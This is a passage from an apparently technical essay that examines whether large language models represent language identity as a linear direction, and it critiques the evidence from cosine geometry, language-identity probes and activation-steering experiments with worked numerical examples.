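The heatmap of absolute values can confirm the sizes in the last column but not the signs.

The cosines depend on the lengths of the vectors. If English is a default that needs no marker, as Harrasse and colleagues suggest, then e is zero and the cosine between English⇒French and French⇒German becomes −0.71. If English lies far from the other three languages, the cosine moves toward zero. The vector f − e could also gain a perpendicular component, for example because French tokens are rarer than English ones. A component of length 3 would change the cosine from −0.50 to −0.21. This effect may explain why the overlaps were low with the ordinary dot product, since the causal inner product reduces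 the influence of rarity.

### The same angles without a concept of language

A bundle of properties gives the same cosines as a separate concept. Suppose that f has a part for language identity and a perpendicular part for spelling, that the other three vectors have the same structure, and that no two languages share any part. If identity makes up 10 per cent of each squared length and spelling 90 per cent, then (f − e)·(g − f) is −(0.1 + 0.9) = −1, as before. Only the sum of the two proportions matters, so the result would be the same with no identity part at all. The angles therefore don't show whether language is a separate concept or a bundle of properties.

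Even words whose vectors have nothing in common could produce the pattern. Suppose every token vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, so that no vector contains information about language. If the English⇒French and French⇒German lists use the same French words, their French averages are identical, and the two directions again have a cosine of −1/2. The German⇒Spanish list shares no tokens with the English⇒French list, so the cosine between those directions is 0.

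The leave-one-out test shows that this isn't the whole explanation, because unrelated differences would not have pointed in a similar direction to the average of the others. But repeated words could still inflate the overlaps. A researcher could check by building the two directions from different French words. If the unrelated part of each difference is five times as long as the language part, directions built this way from 46 pairs each should have a cosine of −0.32 instead of −0.50.

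The angles rule out one simple alternative, that the directions measure only token rarity or some other property with a single scale. If they did, they would all lie on one line and every cosine would be 1 or −1, but English⇒French and German⇒Spanish are nearly perpendicular.

Under Park and colleagues' theory, these two directions need not be perpendicular, because they are not causally separable, but English⇒French and male⇒female must be. Park and colleagues checked this by plotting the scores of all 32,000 tokens on the English⇒French and male⇒female directions, and found no correlation. The plot is a useful illustration but adds no independent evidence, because the correlation equals the cosine in the heatmap. A right angle with gender also would not distinguish language from spelling, since most spelling conventions have little to do with gender.

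### Eight languages in three newer models

Marinov and colleagues formed their 28 pairings from four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). They also added three concepts unrelated to language. They took word pairs among English, German, French and Spanish from *word2word* and used Google Translate for the other four languages.

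The leave-one-out projections were clearest for simple concepts such as male⇒female. Most language pairs separated partially, with German–English among the clearer ones. Marinov and colleagues describe the weaker pairs, such as Dutch–Swedish, as closely related or underrepresented. But German and English are closer than Dutch and Swedish in the standard family tree in *Comparing Germanic, Romance and Slavic* (Heeringa, Gooskens and van Heuven, 2023), which places German, English and Dutch in the West Germanic branch and Swedish in the North Germanic branch. Part of the reason German and English still separated more clearly may be that contact with French has moved English away from its relatives. The amount of training text and the use of Google Translate are other possible reasons.

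Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. The 28 directions form 378 pairs, of which 168 share a language and 210 do not. These pairs are far from independent tests. If each language had one fixed average vector, seven directions would determine the other 21, because English⇒German, for example, would be the sum of English⇒French and French⇒German before scaling.

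Directions involving German also overlapped with capitalisation, as some did in Park and colleagues' heatmap. This suggests that the effect of spelling conventions is not limited to LLaMA-2 or to word pairs written by GPT-4.

Marinov and colleagues also added the directions to the models' hidden states. This shifted the log-odds towards the target language but gave little control over the generated text. When a vector is added at the last layer, the shift is proportional to the word pair's projection on the direction, as with "king" and "King", so a pair with a positive projection must shift the expected way. The log-odds results therefore confirm that the calculation works, but they don't independently test whether the direction represents language.

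The authors name two limits. They rely on translations as a proxy, and all eight languages use the Latin alphabet. They leave a more controlled comparison, using texts with the same content in each language, to future work.

### Triangles and tetrahedra

The analysis also looked for language families. Park et al. (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory from two-valued concepts to categories. They represented a category as a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the category's members, and tested this on more than 900 concepts from the WordNet database. The simplest polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

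Marinov and colleagues found that the four languages in each family form a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to the family's direction. They conclude that the models represent the family and the individual language as approximately separate factors.

The shape itself is weak evidence. Any four points that do not lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and in a space with thousands of dimensions four points almost never lie in one plane. The right angle can also arise without families. Suppose again that all languages have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let m be the average of any four of them. For two languages a and b in the group:

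(a − b)·m = 1/4 − 1/4 = 0

A mixed group such as English, Swedish, French and Italian would therefore form a tetrahedron perpendicular to its average just as well as the four Germanic languages do. Comparing real families with mixed groups would show whether the result depends on the languages being related.

The distances between the corners are more informative than the angles. Marinov and colleagues found that similar languages lie closer together within each tetrahedron, which would not happen if every language had its own unrelated vector.

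### Right angles in high-dimensional space

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues make a more general objection to the work on categories. They argue that the right angles and polytopes found in that work are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" and also appear in settings where they should not.

Two random vectors in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√d. For the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2, this is 0.016, so almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular. This estimate assumes that the vectors spread evenly over all dimensions, which the causal inner product helps to ensure. If half of every vector's squared length lay along a single axis, two otherwise unrelated vectors would have a cosine of about 0.5 or −0.5. Evening out the spread would bring the cosine close to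 zero, whatever the vectors represent.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat the dispute as a question about which inner product supports a claim that two directions are perpendicular. They argue that an angle counts as a property of the model only if it stays the same under coordinate changes that leave the model's output unchanged. Causal cosines pass this test for the stretching and shearing described earlier, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors and cancels the effect. However, these cosines depend on which tokens are in the vocabulary, and an angle that passes the test may still be what unrelated vectors would give.

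The objection makes the near-zero value for English⇒French and German⇒Spanish much weaker evidence. It does not explain the strong overlaps between directions that share French, but the algebra predicts those overlaps whether language is a separate concept or a bundle.

Marinov and colleagues accept that right angles can arise in this way, so they base their case on the remaining overlaps. They argue that these follow known relationships between languages, which random noise would not do. This is a good reply to the objection that the geometry is trivial. In LLaMA-2, for example, an overlap of 0.2 would be more than ten times the typical value for random vectors. But their evidence is a heatmap, and they don't correlate the overlaps with a measure of distance between languages. Related languages also have similar spelling and share tokens, so an overlap that follows relatedness could come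 from the relationship itself or from the shared spelling and tokens.

### Relatedness or shared tokens?

If the model represents language families, some directions that share no language should overlap. Suppose each language vector consists of a family part of length h and a perpendicular part of its own of length 1. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish both lead from a Germanic to a Romance language, so their cosine is:

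h² / (1 + h²)

For h = 0.5 this is 0.20, and for h = 1 it is 0.50. Marinov and colleagues' directions form 210 combinations of two directions without a shared language. In 72 of these, both directions cross between the families and should therefore overlap, while the directions in the other 138 should be close to perpendicular. In LLaMA-2, English⇒French and German⇒Spanish were nearly perpendicular, so the family part seems to be small, at least for these four languages.

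Overlaps can also come from individual words. "Música" means "music" in both Spanish and Portuguese, while French has "musique" and Italian "musica". If "música" is a single token, its vector contributes to both the French⇒Spanish and Italian⇒Portuguese directions. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that token vectors are unrelated and of equal length, and that the two lists have equal numbers of pairs. If a share q of the Spanish tokens also appears on the Portuguese side and the lists share no other tokens, the cosine between the directions is q/2. With 20 per cent of the Spanish tokens shared, the cosine is 0.10, even though nothing in the vectors represents language. Removing every token that appears in more than one language's list would remove this source of overlap.

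Differences in vocabulary and spelling between languages are related but distinct. Heeringa, Golubovic and colleagues (2013), in *Lexical and orthographic distances between Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages*, translated 100 common English nouns into other European languages. They measured lexical distance as the percentage of words without a cognate (a word with the same root) in the other language. For orthographic distance, they counted the letter changes needed to turn one cognate into the other. For example, English "interest" and Swedish "intresse" differ in three of nine positions. The two distances correlated within each family with a medium effect size, so a model's geometry could be compared with both at once, although four languages per family give only six pairs each.

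In these comparisons, "relatedness" mostly means similarity in vocabulary. In the later study, Heeringa and colleagues found that distances in the family trees correlated at 0.85 to 0.89 with lexical distance, more strongly than with differences in pronunciation or syntax. A model that grouped languages by shared words could therefore produce groups much like those in a family tree, without representing the languages' grammar or history.

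Languages in different scripts provide a stronger test because their words share few tokens. In *Similarity All The Way Up*, Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026) compared 38 Indo-European languages in 12 models. For each language, they ran 7,500 web sentences through each model and estimated how the hidden states were distributed. They then grouped languages with similar distributions into a tree and compared it with a reference tree based on cognates.

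The trees largely agreed. The models grouped Hindi with Urdu, although Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu an Arabic-based script. They also placed Persian near the languages of northern India rather than with Arabic, whose script it shares. But Slavic languages written in Cyrillic clustered separately from those written in Latin script. Rakshit and colleagues conclude that relatedness between languages matters most and that script modifies its effect.

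This is the best evidence for Marinov and colleagues' reply, but subject matter could also explain part of the result. The sentences were not translations of one another, and web pages in Hindi and Urdu may cover more of the same places and events than pages in Hindi and Swedish. In two small models, the similarity to the reference tree also began to appear by the hundredth training step, when they had probably learned little beyond which tokens are common. Token frequencies alone could therefore produce part of the tree. Some groupings, such as Greek with Welsh, remain unexplained.

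Experiments that control the vocabulary suggest that shared tokens have an effect of their own, separate from how related the languages are. In *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025), Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues trained bilingual models that differed in how many tokens the two languages shared. Any kind of overlap led to hidden representations that captured relationships of meaning across the languages, and this effect was much weaker with separate vocabularies. They did not measure language directions, but the result makes it harder to treat shared tokens as a harmless side effect of relatedness. However, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that models' syntactic mechanisms transfer better between similar languages, and that some transfer remains between languages in different scripts. Shared tokens therefore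 can't explain everything that related languages have in common inside a model.

Directions built from hidden states show a similar mixture. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering language models, the directions within each of the Romance, Germanic and Slavic groups had high cosines with one another. The Slavic group included Russian and Ukrainian, which use Cyrillic, and Polish, Czech and Slovak, which use Latin script, so a shared script cannot explain the high cosines in that group.

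Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, averaged the differences between hidden states for English texts and their translations into other languages. They too found clusters of related languages, but a language's nearest neighbour was not always its closest relative. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the language closest to Spanish was French, although the comparison included Galician, a much closer relative, and the language closest to Galician was Catalan. Spanish and French have large amounts of text online, while Galician and Catalan have far less, so the amount of training data may explain these neighbours better than language family does. Differences in how the translations were made could also contribute.

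Such directions need a different baseline. Kirtane and Huang's all start from English, so English⇒French and English⇒Spanish would have a cosine of +1/2 even if the languages had equally long, perpendicular vectors. Only a cosine above 1/2 would suggest that French and Spanish are especially similar. The baseline would also change if the English vector were longer or shorter than the others.

Serbian is very similar to Croatian and is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script, so comparing the two languages could help to separate the effect of relatedness from that of shared tokens. A researcher could build directions for English⇒Croatian, English⇒Serbian in Latin script and English⇒Serbian in Cyrillic, using different English words for each and no shared tokens. If the Cyrillic direction were as close to the Croatian one as the Latin-script Serbian direction is, relatedness would be the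 better explanation for the similarity between related languages. If it were much further away, that similarity would depend largely on script.

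## What do language-identity probes detect?

A language-identity probe is a simple classifier that reads the language of a text from a model's hidden states. To train one for English and French, researchers run labelled sentences through the model and record a hidden state h for each sentence at one layer. They then adjust a weight vector w and a constant b until this formula predicts the labels as well as possible:

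P(French | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training the probe does not change the model. The researchers measure the probe's accuracy on held-out sentences. Because the probe's weight vector w points from English towards French, it also provides a language direction without translation pairs.

A probe's direction can differ a lot from an average difference. If the hidden states of both languages form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are:

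w = Σ⁻¹ (French mean − English mean)

The average difference gives most weight to properties that differ by a large amount between the languages, whereas the probe gives most weight to properties that differ reliably. In an invented example, French and English texts differ by 3 along a topic axis with a variance of 9, and by 1 along an accent axis with a variance of 0.1. The average difference, (3, 1), has a cosine of 0.95 with the topic axis, while the probe's weights, (0.33, 10), have a cosine above 0.99 with the accent axis. In *CLaS-Bench*, average differences were better than probe directions at changing a model's output language.

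### What high accuracy leaves open

High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain information about the language, but a single cue can produce that accuracy. Suppose one French word in six has an accent, English words have none, and accents occur independently. The probability that a 20-word French sentence has at least one accent is then 1 − (5/6)²⁰, or 97 per cent. A probe that responded only to accents would classify about 99 per cent of a balanced set of such sentences correctly, but it would classify French sentences without accents, such as "Le roi est mort", as English.

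A probe can also memorise individual words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) checks for this with a control that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers give every word a random label, train a second probe on these labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. The method suits grammatical categories better than language identity, because a word's language depends mostly on the word itself. A probe that had memorised "roi" as French would label it correctly, but this would not be evidence for a general representation of French. A stricter check is to test the probe on sentences that contain none of the words in its training data.

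A model's predictions may depend little on information that a probe detects correctly. Verma and colleagues trained probes to predict properties of a language, such as its syntax and family, from groups of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. The probes scored about as well on neurons that responded to a language only in normal word order as on neurons that also responded to shuffled text. But setting the neurons that also responded to shuffled text to zero raised the model's perplexity on Hindi to 2.79 times its original value, compared with 1.08 times for the other group.

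Blum and colleagues found a related effect in small models trained on invented facts. Language information remained in the hidden states after the models had learned the facts and no longer needed that information to guess the answers.

### Average vectors and language-sensitive axes

Researchers had represented the difference between two languages as a single vector before Park and colleagues did. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, ran 5,000 English–German sentence pairs through Multilingual BERT, a Google model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They averaged the hidden states within each sentence, subtracted each English vector from its German counterpart and averaged the differences. They then added this average difference to each English sentence's vector and looked for the nearest German one.

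In all but the lowest layers, the nearest sentence was the correct translation more than half the time. English–Russian and Hindi–Urdu gave similar results. One vector can therefore bring many sentences close to their translations, although the experiment has no comparison without the vector. It also does not show what the vector contains, since accents and differences in token count would contribute to the vector too.

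Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, studied 88 languages in XLM-R, a model of the same type. They found that hidden states vary along similar directions in every language, especially in the middle layers, and that the languages differ mainly in their means. They call the axes along which the means differ "language-sensitive". Other axes, which they call "language-neutral", encode features such as token position and part of speech.

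The language-sensitive axes were tested by moving hidden states from one language's mean to another's and projecting them onto the second language's main directions. The share of predicted tokens in the second language's vocabulary rose from 10 to 47 per cent. The initial 10 per cent came from tokens that both languages use.

Chang and colleagues found that the axes that best separated languages grouped them loosely by family in the middle layers, but more by script in the early layers and the last one. A probe may therefore detect different cues at different layers. The study used web text instead of translations, so differences in subject matter could also have affected the average representation of each language.

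### Near-perfect accuracy after one layer

*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, by JaeSeong Kim and Suan Lee, applies probes to all 268 layers of six models. For each language (English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese), it uses 5,000 training sentences and 2,500 test sentences. The sentences come from XNLI, a dataset of English sentences and their translations, so topic should differ little between languages.

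The probes read the hidden state at the last token of a sentence. After the first layer, accuracy for French was between 99.6 and 99.9 per cent in five models and 90.7 per cent in the sixth, GPT-OSS-20B. Before that layer, average accuracy over the five languages was between 18 and 20 per cent, about the level of chance. Kim and Lee report an overall accuracy of 99.8 per cent for the linear probes, but their averages over the layers of each model are lower, from 85.5 to 96.2 per cent. Nonlinear probes were barely more accurate, except in GPT-OSS-20B, where the gain was 4.5 percentage points.

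Kim and Lee suggest that the jump after the first layer reflects a mechanism built into the architecture for separating languages. A simpler explanation is that before this layer, the probe's input is only the embedding of the last token, which is often a full stop and carries little information about the language. The first layer adds information from earlier tokens. Copying some trace of "roi" or "maison" to the last position would be enough for a probe to recognise French, so the jump does not require an abstract representation of language.

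### Which tokens lie near the French direction?

Kim and Lee also compared the probe directions with the vectors of the tokens that each model can output. They assigned every token to the language direction with which it had the highest cosine. For each language, they chose the layer where its direction received the most tokens and calculated what percentage of these tokens belonged to the language:

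| Models | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-centred | 69.05 | 3.90 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Trained on English and Chinese | 54.13 | 16.43 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The study concludes that models distinguish languages by internal structures shaped by the training corpus, not by surface features. The low figures for French seem to support this, but they depend heavily on how the study recognises French tokens. Its character rules look for accented letters, so they miss most French words, such as "roi", "maison" and "avril", which have none. If such words are counted as English, this would also help to explain the high figures for English.

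The metric also has a low maximum. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe assigned 26.9 per cent of the vocabulary, or about 34,000 tokens, to the French direction. Suppose 0.8 per cent of all tokens have French accents. If the probe assigned tokens at random, 0.8 per cent of those near the French direction would count as French, and even if it assigned every accented token to French, the figure would be only 0.8/0.269, or 3.0 per cent. A value of 0.8 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of accented tokens in the whole vocabulary.

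Chinese characters are easy to recognise, so the Chinese figures avoid the first problem. But a tokenizer built for a corpus with a lot of Chinese text probably has more Chinese tokens. If the share of Chinese tokens were four times as large in one vocabulary as in another, random assignment alone would give a ratio of four, close to the 4.2 in the table. The training corpus may well affect the directions, but this comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the vocabulary's make-up.

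Even an accurate count of French tokens would not show whether the probes rely on surface features, because a hidden state could encode accents or letter sequences along a direction unrelated to the output vectors of accented tokens. This is especially likely in early layers, which are far from the output. The French direction received the most tokens near the bottom of three models, around the middle of two and near the top of one, so the comparison with output vectors often involved layers whose hidden states do not directly determine the model's choice of token.

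### Controls for script, vocabulary and topic

Experiments that change one property at a time give better evidence about which cues probes use. Gurgurov and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish two scripts of the same language, and its accuracy was almost perfect in the later layers. A Hindi–English probe could therefore reach the same accuracy by detecting script alone.

Their probe performed close to chance in the early layers, which is surprising because Devanagari and Latin text share hardly any tokens. The information must have been present in some form, so the low accuracy may reflect how they averaged the hidden states or trained the probe. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent.

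*A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) found that ParsBERT, a Persian model, has many neurons specific to Japanese and a moderate number for Hindi and Russian, but few or none for English, French, German and Turkish. This pattern is also consistent with an effect of script, since the last four languages all use the Latin alphabet. The study suggests that the model either encodes their identity weakly or spreads it over shared neurons. A probe can combine small signals from many neurons, so French may be easy to detect even if no neuron is specific to it.

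Karne found that unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts overlap more with each other than with English sentences, but the difference was smaller in larger models. In the smallest model, the average similarity was about 0.42 between the two Serbian scripts and 0.25 between Serbian and English. In the largest, the figures were 0.21 and 0.16. Karne did not train a language probe. A direct test would be to train one to separate English from Latin-script Serbian, then apply it to Cyrillic Serbian.

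Shared vocabulary is a more relevant control for English and French. Blum and colleagues trained their first models with separate words for two artificial languages, so nearly every token revealed the language. They then split the same text into characters, which forced the models to combine many tokens to recognise the language. One version had both languages in lower case, and another had the second language in capitals.

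The models with the capital-letter cue separated the languages more and were worse at recalling facts across languages. The two versions differed only in case, so a spelling convention can increase the language separation that a probe detects. Real English and French capitalize far fewer words differently, and their typical letter sequences are probably a stronger cue.

A similar experiment with English and French could use translated sentences in lower case, with accents removed and no words shared between training and test data. If a probe still worked, it could not be relying on accents, capitals or memorised words, but it could still be using letter sequences or grammar.

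### Pushing a prediction towards another language

Changing the information a probe detects can test whether the model uses it. Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023), in *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, did this with Multilingual BERT and XLM-R, which predict a masked word from the text on both sides. They paired English with Spanish and Finnish, which share its script, and with Hindi and Korean, which do not. Finnish and Korean are outside English's language family.

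For each pair, one study trained a linear classifier on single tokens from 1,500 sentences per language. It then removed the part of the hidden states along the classifier's direction, trained another classifier on the rest, and repeated this for four rounds. Language could still be partly predicted from what remained. In XLM-R, reducing the classifier to chance took about 32 rounds, and by then the model's predictions were gibberish. This suggests that a single classifier direction misses some of the language information. However, the number of rounds does not measure how many directions language occupies, because later work showed that this removal method is not optimal.

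They then put the removed parts back, pointing towards the chosen language and enlarged:

h′ = h₀ + α Σᵢ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

Here h₀ is the hidden state after removal, and the vectors wᵢ are the classifier directions, scaled to length one and pointing towards the chosen language. The main tests use α = 3, so a hidden state that lies 0.4 on the English side of one classifier, for example, ends up 1.2 on the Spanish side.

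The test sentences each had one masked word, such as "cherry" in "I ate a cherry". Srinivasan and colleagues compared the probability of this word, its Spanish translation "cereza", a random English word, a random Spanish word and a word from a third language. The random words had as many tokens as the target word in the same language, so token count could not explain a difference between them. The table shows how often the probabilities moved as expected when the researchers pushed a sentence towards the other language:

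| Word | Expected change | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | falls | 98% | 99% |
| Random word in the original language | falls | 93% | 96% |
| Translation | rises | 98% | 92% |
| Random word in the other language | rises | 98% | 92% |

Words from the third language changed little. This is evidence against token rarity as the main explanation, since a push towards rare tokens should have raised rare words in every language. The results were similar whether or not the paired languages shared a script, so the effect does not require a change of script. The classifiers could still have relied on script for Hindi and on spelling for Spanish.

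Translations rose no more often than random words. In one example, the researchers pushed the prediction for "One day while Cat was wandering about, he came to a" towards Spanish. The most likely words then included "la", "del" and "más", which are common in Spanish but do not fit the sentence. This made Spanish more likely in general but did not translate the missing word.

The softmax rule helps explain why. Adding a fixed vector to the last hidden state of a model like LLaMA-2 shifts the log-odds between any two words by the same amount whatever the text is, so the vector cannot specifically favour the translation of the missing word. "Cereza" may still be more likely than a random Spanish word after "I ate a", but that advantage comes from the original hidden state. Srinivasan and colleagues changed the last layer in a slightly more complicated way, so this holds only approximately. Their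 result is compatible with the two languages sharing representations of meaning, because it concerns changes in probability and not which Spanish word was most likely.

This fits the earlier calculation that matching translation pairs correctly doesn't change their average. A direction built from such pairs doesn't contain a rule for turning "king" into "roi".

The first experiment does not fully control for topic. The English and Hindi sentences came from one parallel corpus, but the Spanish and Finnish sentences came from the European Parliament and the Korean ones from the web. The English–Spanish classifier could therefore have learned to recognise parliamentary text rather than Spanish.

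In a second experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of the words in each sentence with dictionary translations. Each sentence then contained both languages, so topic could not separate them. The results were similar, although in XLM-R the correct answer in the other language rose in 95 per cent of cases and a random word rose in 86 per cent. This difference may indicate a small preference for translations. The experiment covered English, Hindi and Korean, which all use different scripts. A test for English and French would need to combine a shared script with full control of topic, which neither experiment did.

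### The word-pair direction as a probe

Park and colleagues used their directions from word pairs as probes. They took the dot product of the French⇒Spanish direction with the last hidden state of French and Spanish Wikipedia passages of random length. As they expected, French passages tended to have negative scores and Spanish ones positive scores. Marinov and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and more language pairs, including English and French, and reported clear separation along the relevant directions. German⇒English scores for French and Spanish passages overlapped substantially, so not every language direction separates every pair.

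These directions had a harder task than an ordinary probe, because the researchers built them from single words and never trained them on passages. But much of their success follows from the score itself, which averages log-odds between French and Spanish words. Any competent model gives French words higher odds after French text. The test therefore confirms that the direction tracks the language the model expects next, but it would succeed whether the model recognised French from its grammar, accents or a few common words.

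Park and colleagues note that the passages "are not counterfactual pairs", and topic is one likely difference. French Wikipedia probably has more passages about France, and Spanish Wikipedia more about Spain and Latin America. A researcher could separate the two influences by using passages about both countries in both languages. In an invented example, the average French⇒Spanish scores are:

| Passage language | About France | About Spain |
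|---|---|---|
| French | −0.30 | −0.22 |
| Spanish | +0.20 | +0.28 |

Changing the language raises the score by 0.50, and changing the topic raises it by 0.08. Comparing French passages about France with Spanish passages about Spain would give a difference of 0.58, with the effect of topic counted as an effect of language. Using translations of the same passages would remove the topic difference more simply, though translated text can differ in style from text originally written in the language.

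### When two probes disagree

The choice of probe can also change which language a hidden state appears to be in. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares two kinds of probe across up to 12 models and 27 languages. One fits a bell-shaped distribution to each language's hidden states at each layer and calculates which language a new hidden state most probably belongs to. The other treats a middle-layer hidden state as if it came from the last layer, multiplies it by the unembedding vectors, and identifies the language of the resulting words.

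The two probes disagreed systematically. The second found more English in the middle layers, while the first gave more weight to the languages of the task. The gap was largest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. A hidden state's position among other hidden states and its product with the unembedding vectors are different measurements, so a state can lie close to those for French text and still produce English words. English's larger share of the training text may also explain part of its lead.

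Adjusting the second probe also changed its results. When Bayazit and colleagues mapped each middle-layer state to a prediction of the final state before applying the probe, the results shifted towards the languages of the task. They caution that this mapping may partly replace the language of the middle layer with that of the eventual output.

An English–French direction built from unembedding vectors measures which words a hidden state favours, as the second probe does. A direction averaged from hidden states measures the hidden state's position, as the first probe does. The two directions could therefore disagree about the same French sentence in the middle layers.

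Bayazit and colleagues found that their results changed only modestly between subject areas such as science and the humanities, so it is less likely that one subject area produced the disagreement. Topic could still be a cue, because the French questions within each area could cover different topics from the English ones.

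## Does adding a language direction change the language and nothing else?

If a direction represents only language, adding it while a model answers an English question should produce the same answer in French, with the same meaning, style and quality. Some changes come with any translation, such as choosing a gender for "small" in French. A fair test therefore compares the result with the answer the same model writes when a user asks for French.

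A direction could pass this test and still contain more than language identity. A vector that combined language identity with French spelling would pass, because any French answer has French spelling. The test is better at detecting components such as topic, formality or a preference for common words, which can change an answer without changing its language.

### Steering at the last layer

Park and colleagues steered LLaMA-2 with directions built from unembedding vectors. They add α times the hidden-state version of a direction γ̄ to the last hidden state, where α sets the strength. For any two tokens y and y′, the log-odds of y against y′ then change by:

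α ⟨γ̄, γ(y) − γ(y′)⟩

Steering at the last layer therefore gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty, whatever the model is writing about.

Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate test contexts and kept 15 in which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king", such as "Long live the". They raised α from 0 to 0.4 and tracked the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king". Adding the male⇒female direction raised the odds of "queen" without changing those of "King". Adding the French⇒Spanish direction barely changed either, as the theory predicts for a concept separable from gender and capitalization.

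This experiment tests very little. The 15 contexts amount to a single measurement of each ratio, because the change does not depend on the text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 31,999 independent ratios, and the experiment covers only two. All the words are English, so the plot doesn't show whether Spanish words became more likely relative to French ones. Park and colleagues plotted the same two ratios for English⇒French, but as arrows without numbers.

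The ratio of "queen" to "king" is still a useful check for English⇒French, because it would change if the word list had introduced a shift towards masculine forms. Suppose the dot products after "Long live the" are 3 for "king", 1 for "queen", −1 for "roi" and −3 for "reine". A pure language direction could add 4 to both French words and nothing to the English ones, leaving the log-odds of "queen" against "king" at −2. If the direction also added 0.5 to masculine words and subtracted 0.5 from feminine ones, the log-odds would fall to −3.

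In another of their examples, the context was "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", and adding male⇒female at α = 0.2 made "her" the most likely next token. Park and colleagues list "her" among the words that reflect the concept. But it already ranked fourth before steering, probably as the beginning of "hereditary". A push towards feminine words may therefore have made "hereditary" more likely too, because it shares a token with "her". In the same way, a push towards French would make the token "pain", which is French for "bread", more likely in an English medical text, where it is the English word.

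### Steering in earlier layers

Most steering studies instead average the hidden states of sentences in each language and add the difference between the averages at an earlier layer. The later layers then process the changed state with the rest of the text, so the effect can differ from one text to the next. Adding a French direction at a middle layer could make the model produce the French word that fits the context, which a fixed bonus for French tokens cannot do.

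Results for one kind of direction are therefore weak evidence about the other. Middle-layer steering may produce good French because later layers correct flaws in the vector, so the unembedding direction could still shift the output toward capital letters or masculine forms. A middle-layer vector could also change the topic even if an unembedding direction does not affect "queen" and "king".

*CLaS-Bench* has the broadest results for French. It asks 70 questions in each of 32 languages and steers every answer towards one target language. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of answers in the target language and a relevance percentage, based on a second model's grades from 0 to 2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.4 for French when steered with average differences, compared with 66.8 when an English prompt asked for French. A score of 96.4 requires both percentages to be at least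 93.

The language can therefore change while the answer stays on topic. But the relevance grade is coarse, and an answer with different facts can still be fully relevant. The vectors also came from web text rather than translations, so they probably contained some difference in subject matter that the score did not detect.

### A language axis in seven models

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used translated sentences and measured more of the side effects. It covers English–Chinese in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters, and English–Spanish and Chinese–Spanish in the two smallest. It does not include French, so English–Spanish is the closest comparison.

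For each model and layer, Srivastav recorded the hidden state at the last token of each sentence in 10,000 or 20,000 translation pairs from United Nations documents. Principal component analysis found the 150 perpendicular axes along which these states vary most. The language axis is the one that best separates the two languages, judged by the distance between their averages relative to the spread within each language. Steering moves a state along this axis by α times the distance between the two averages, so α = 1 moves a typical state from one language's average position to the other's.

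An average difference usually has components along many of the 150 axes, so using only the language axis can exclude some unwanted differences. However, properties that vary with language, such as spelling, can lie on the same axis. Steering Qwen 3.5-2B along the language axis switched 24.5 per cent of answers to Chinese and 47.5 per cent to English. Steering with the average difference switched 11.2 per cent and 25.2 per cent, respectively, when it changed the hidden states by the same amount.

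This does not necessarily contradict *CLaS-Bench*, where a method based on principal components scored only 19.3 for French. That method analysed each language separately after subtracting the language's own average, which removes the difference between languages that steering needs.

As a control, Srivastav added random vectors of the same length as the language vector. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering English prompts towards Chinese at layer 18 made 99.4% of the charactersChinese, compared with 2.7% for the random vector. Steering towards English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random vector reduced it only to 86.6%. The switch is therefore not a general effect of disturbing the model. But the control does not show which property of the language vector causes the switch, because a random vector is also nearly perpendicular to the directions for script, spelling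 and token rarity. Adding a rarity direction of the same length would be more informative.

Steering also worked for English and Spanish, which share a script, so a language axis can work without a change of script. In Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, steering towards Spanish worked best at layers 5–7 and 17–21. At layer 17 with α = 3, an automatic classifier gave the answers a Spanish probability of 1.000. Steering back towards English worked best at layers 12–17. Llama-3.2-1B switched to Spanish across a broad range of early and middle layers, and to English across a narrower range. Both directions use the same axis with opposite signs, so the difference in effective layers suggests that the result depends heavily on how the rest of the model responds.

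### Why is steering towards English easier?

Srivastav counted an answer as successful if its score for the target language was at least 0.8 and less than half of it was repetition. The table gives the percentage of successful answers over all the layers and strengths tested:

| Model | Other language | Away from English | Towards English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-2B | Chinese | 28.8 | 51.8 |
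| Llama-3.2-1B | Chinese | 14.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | Chinese | 6.6 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese | 13.7 | 36.5 |
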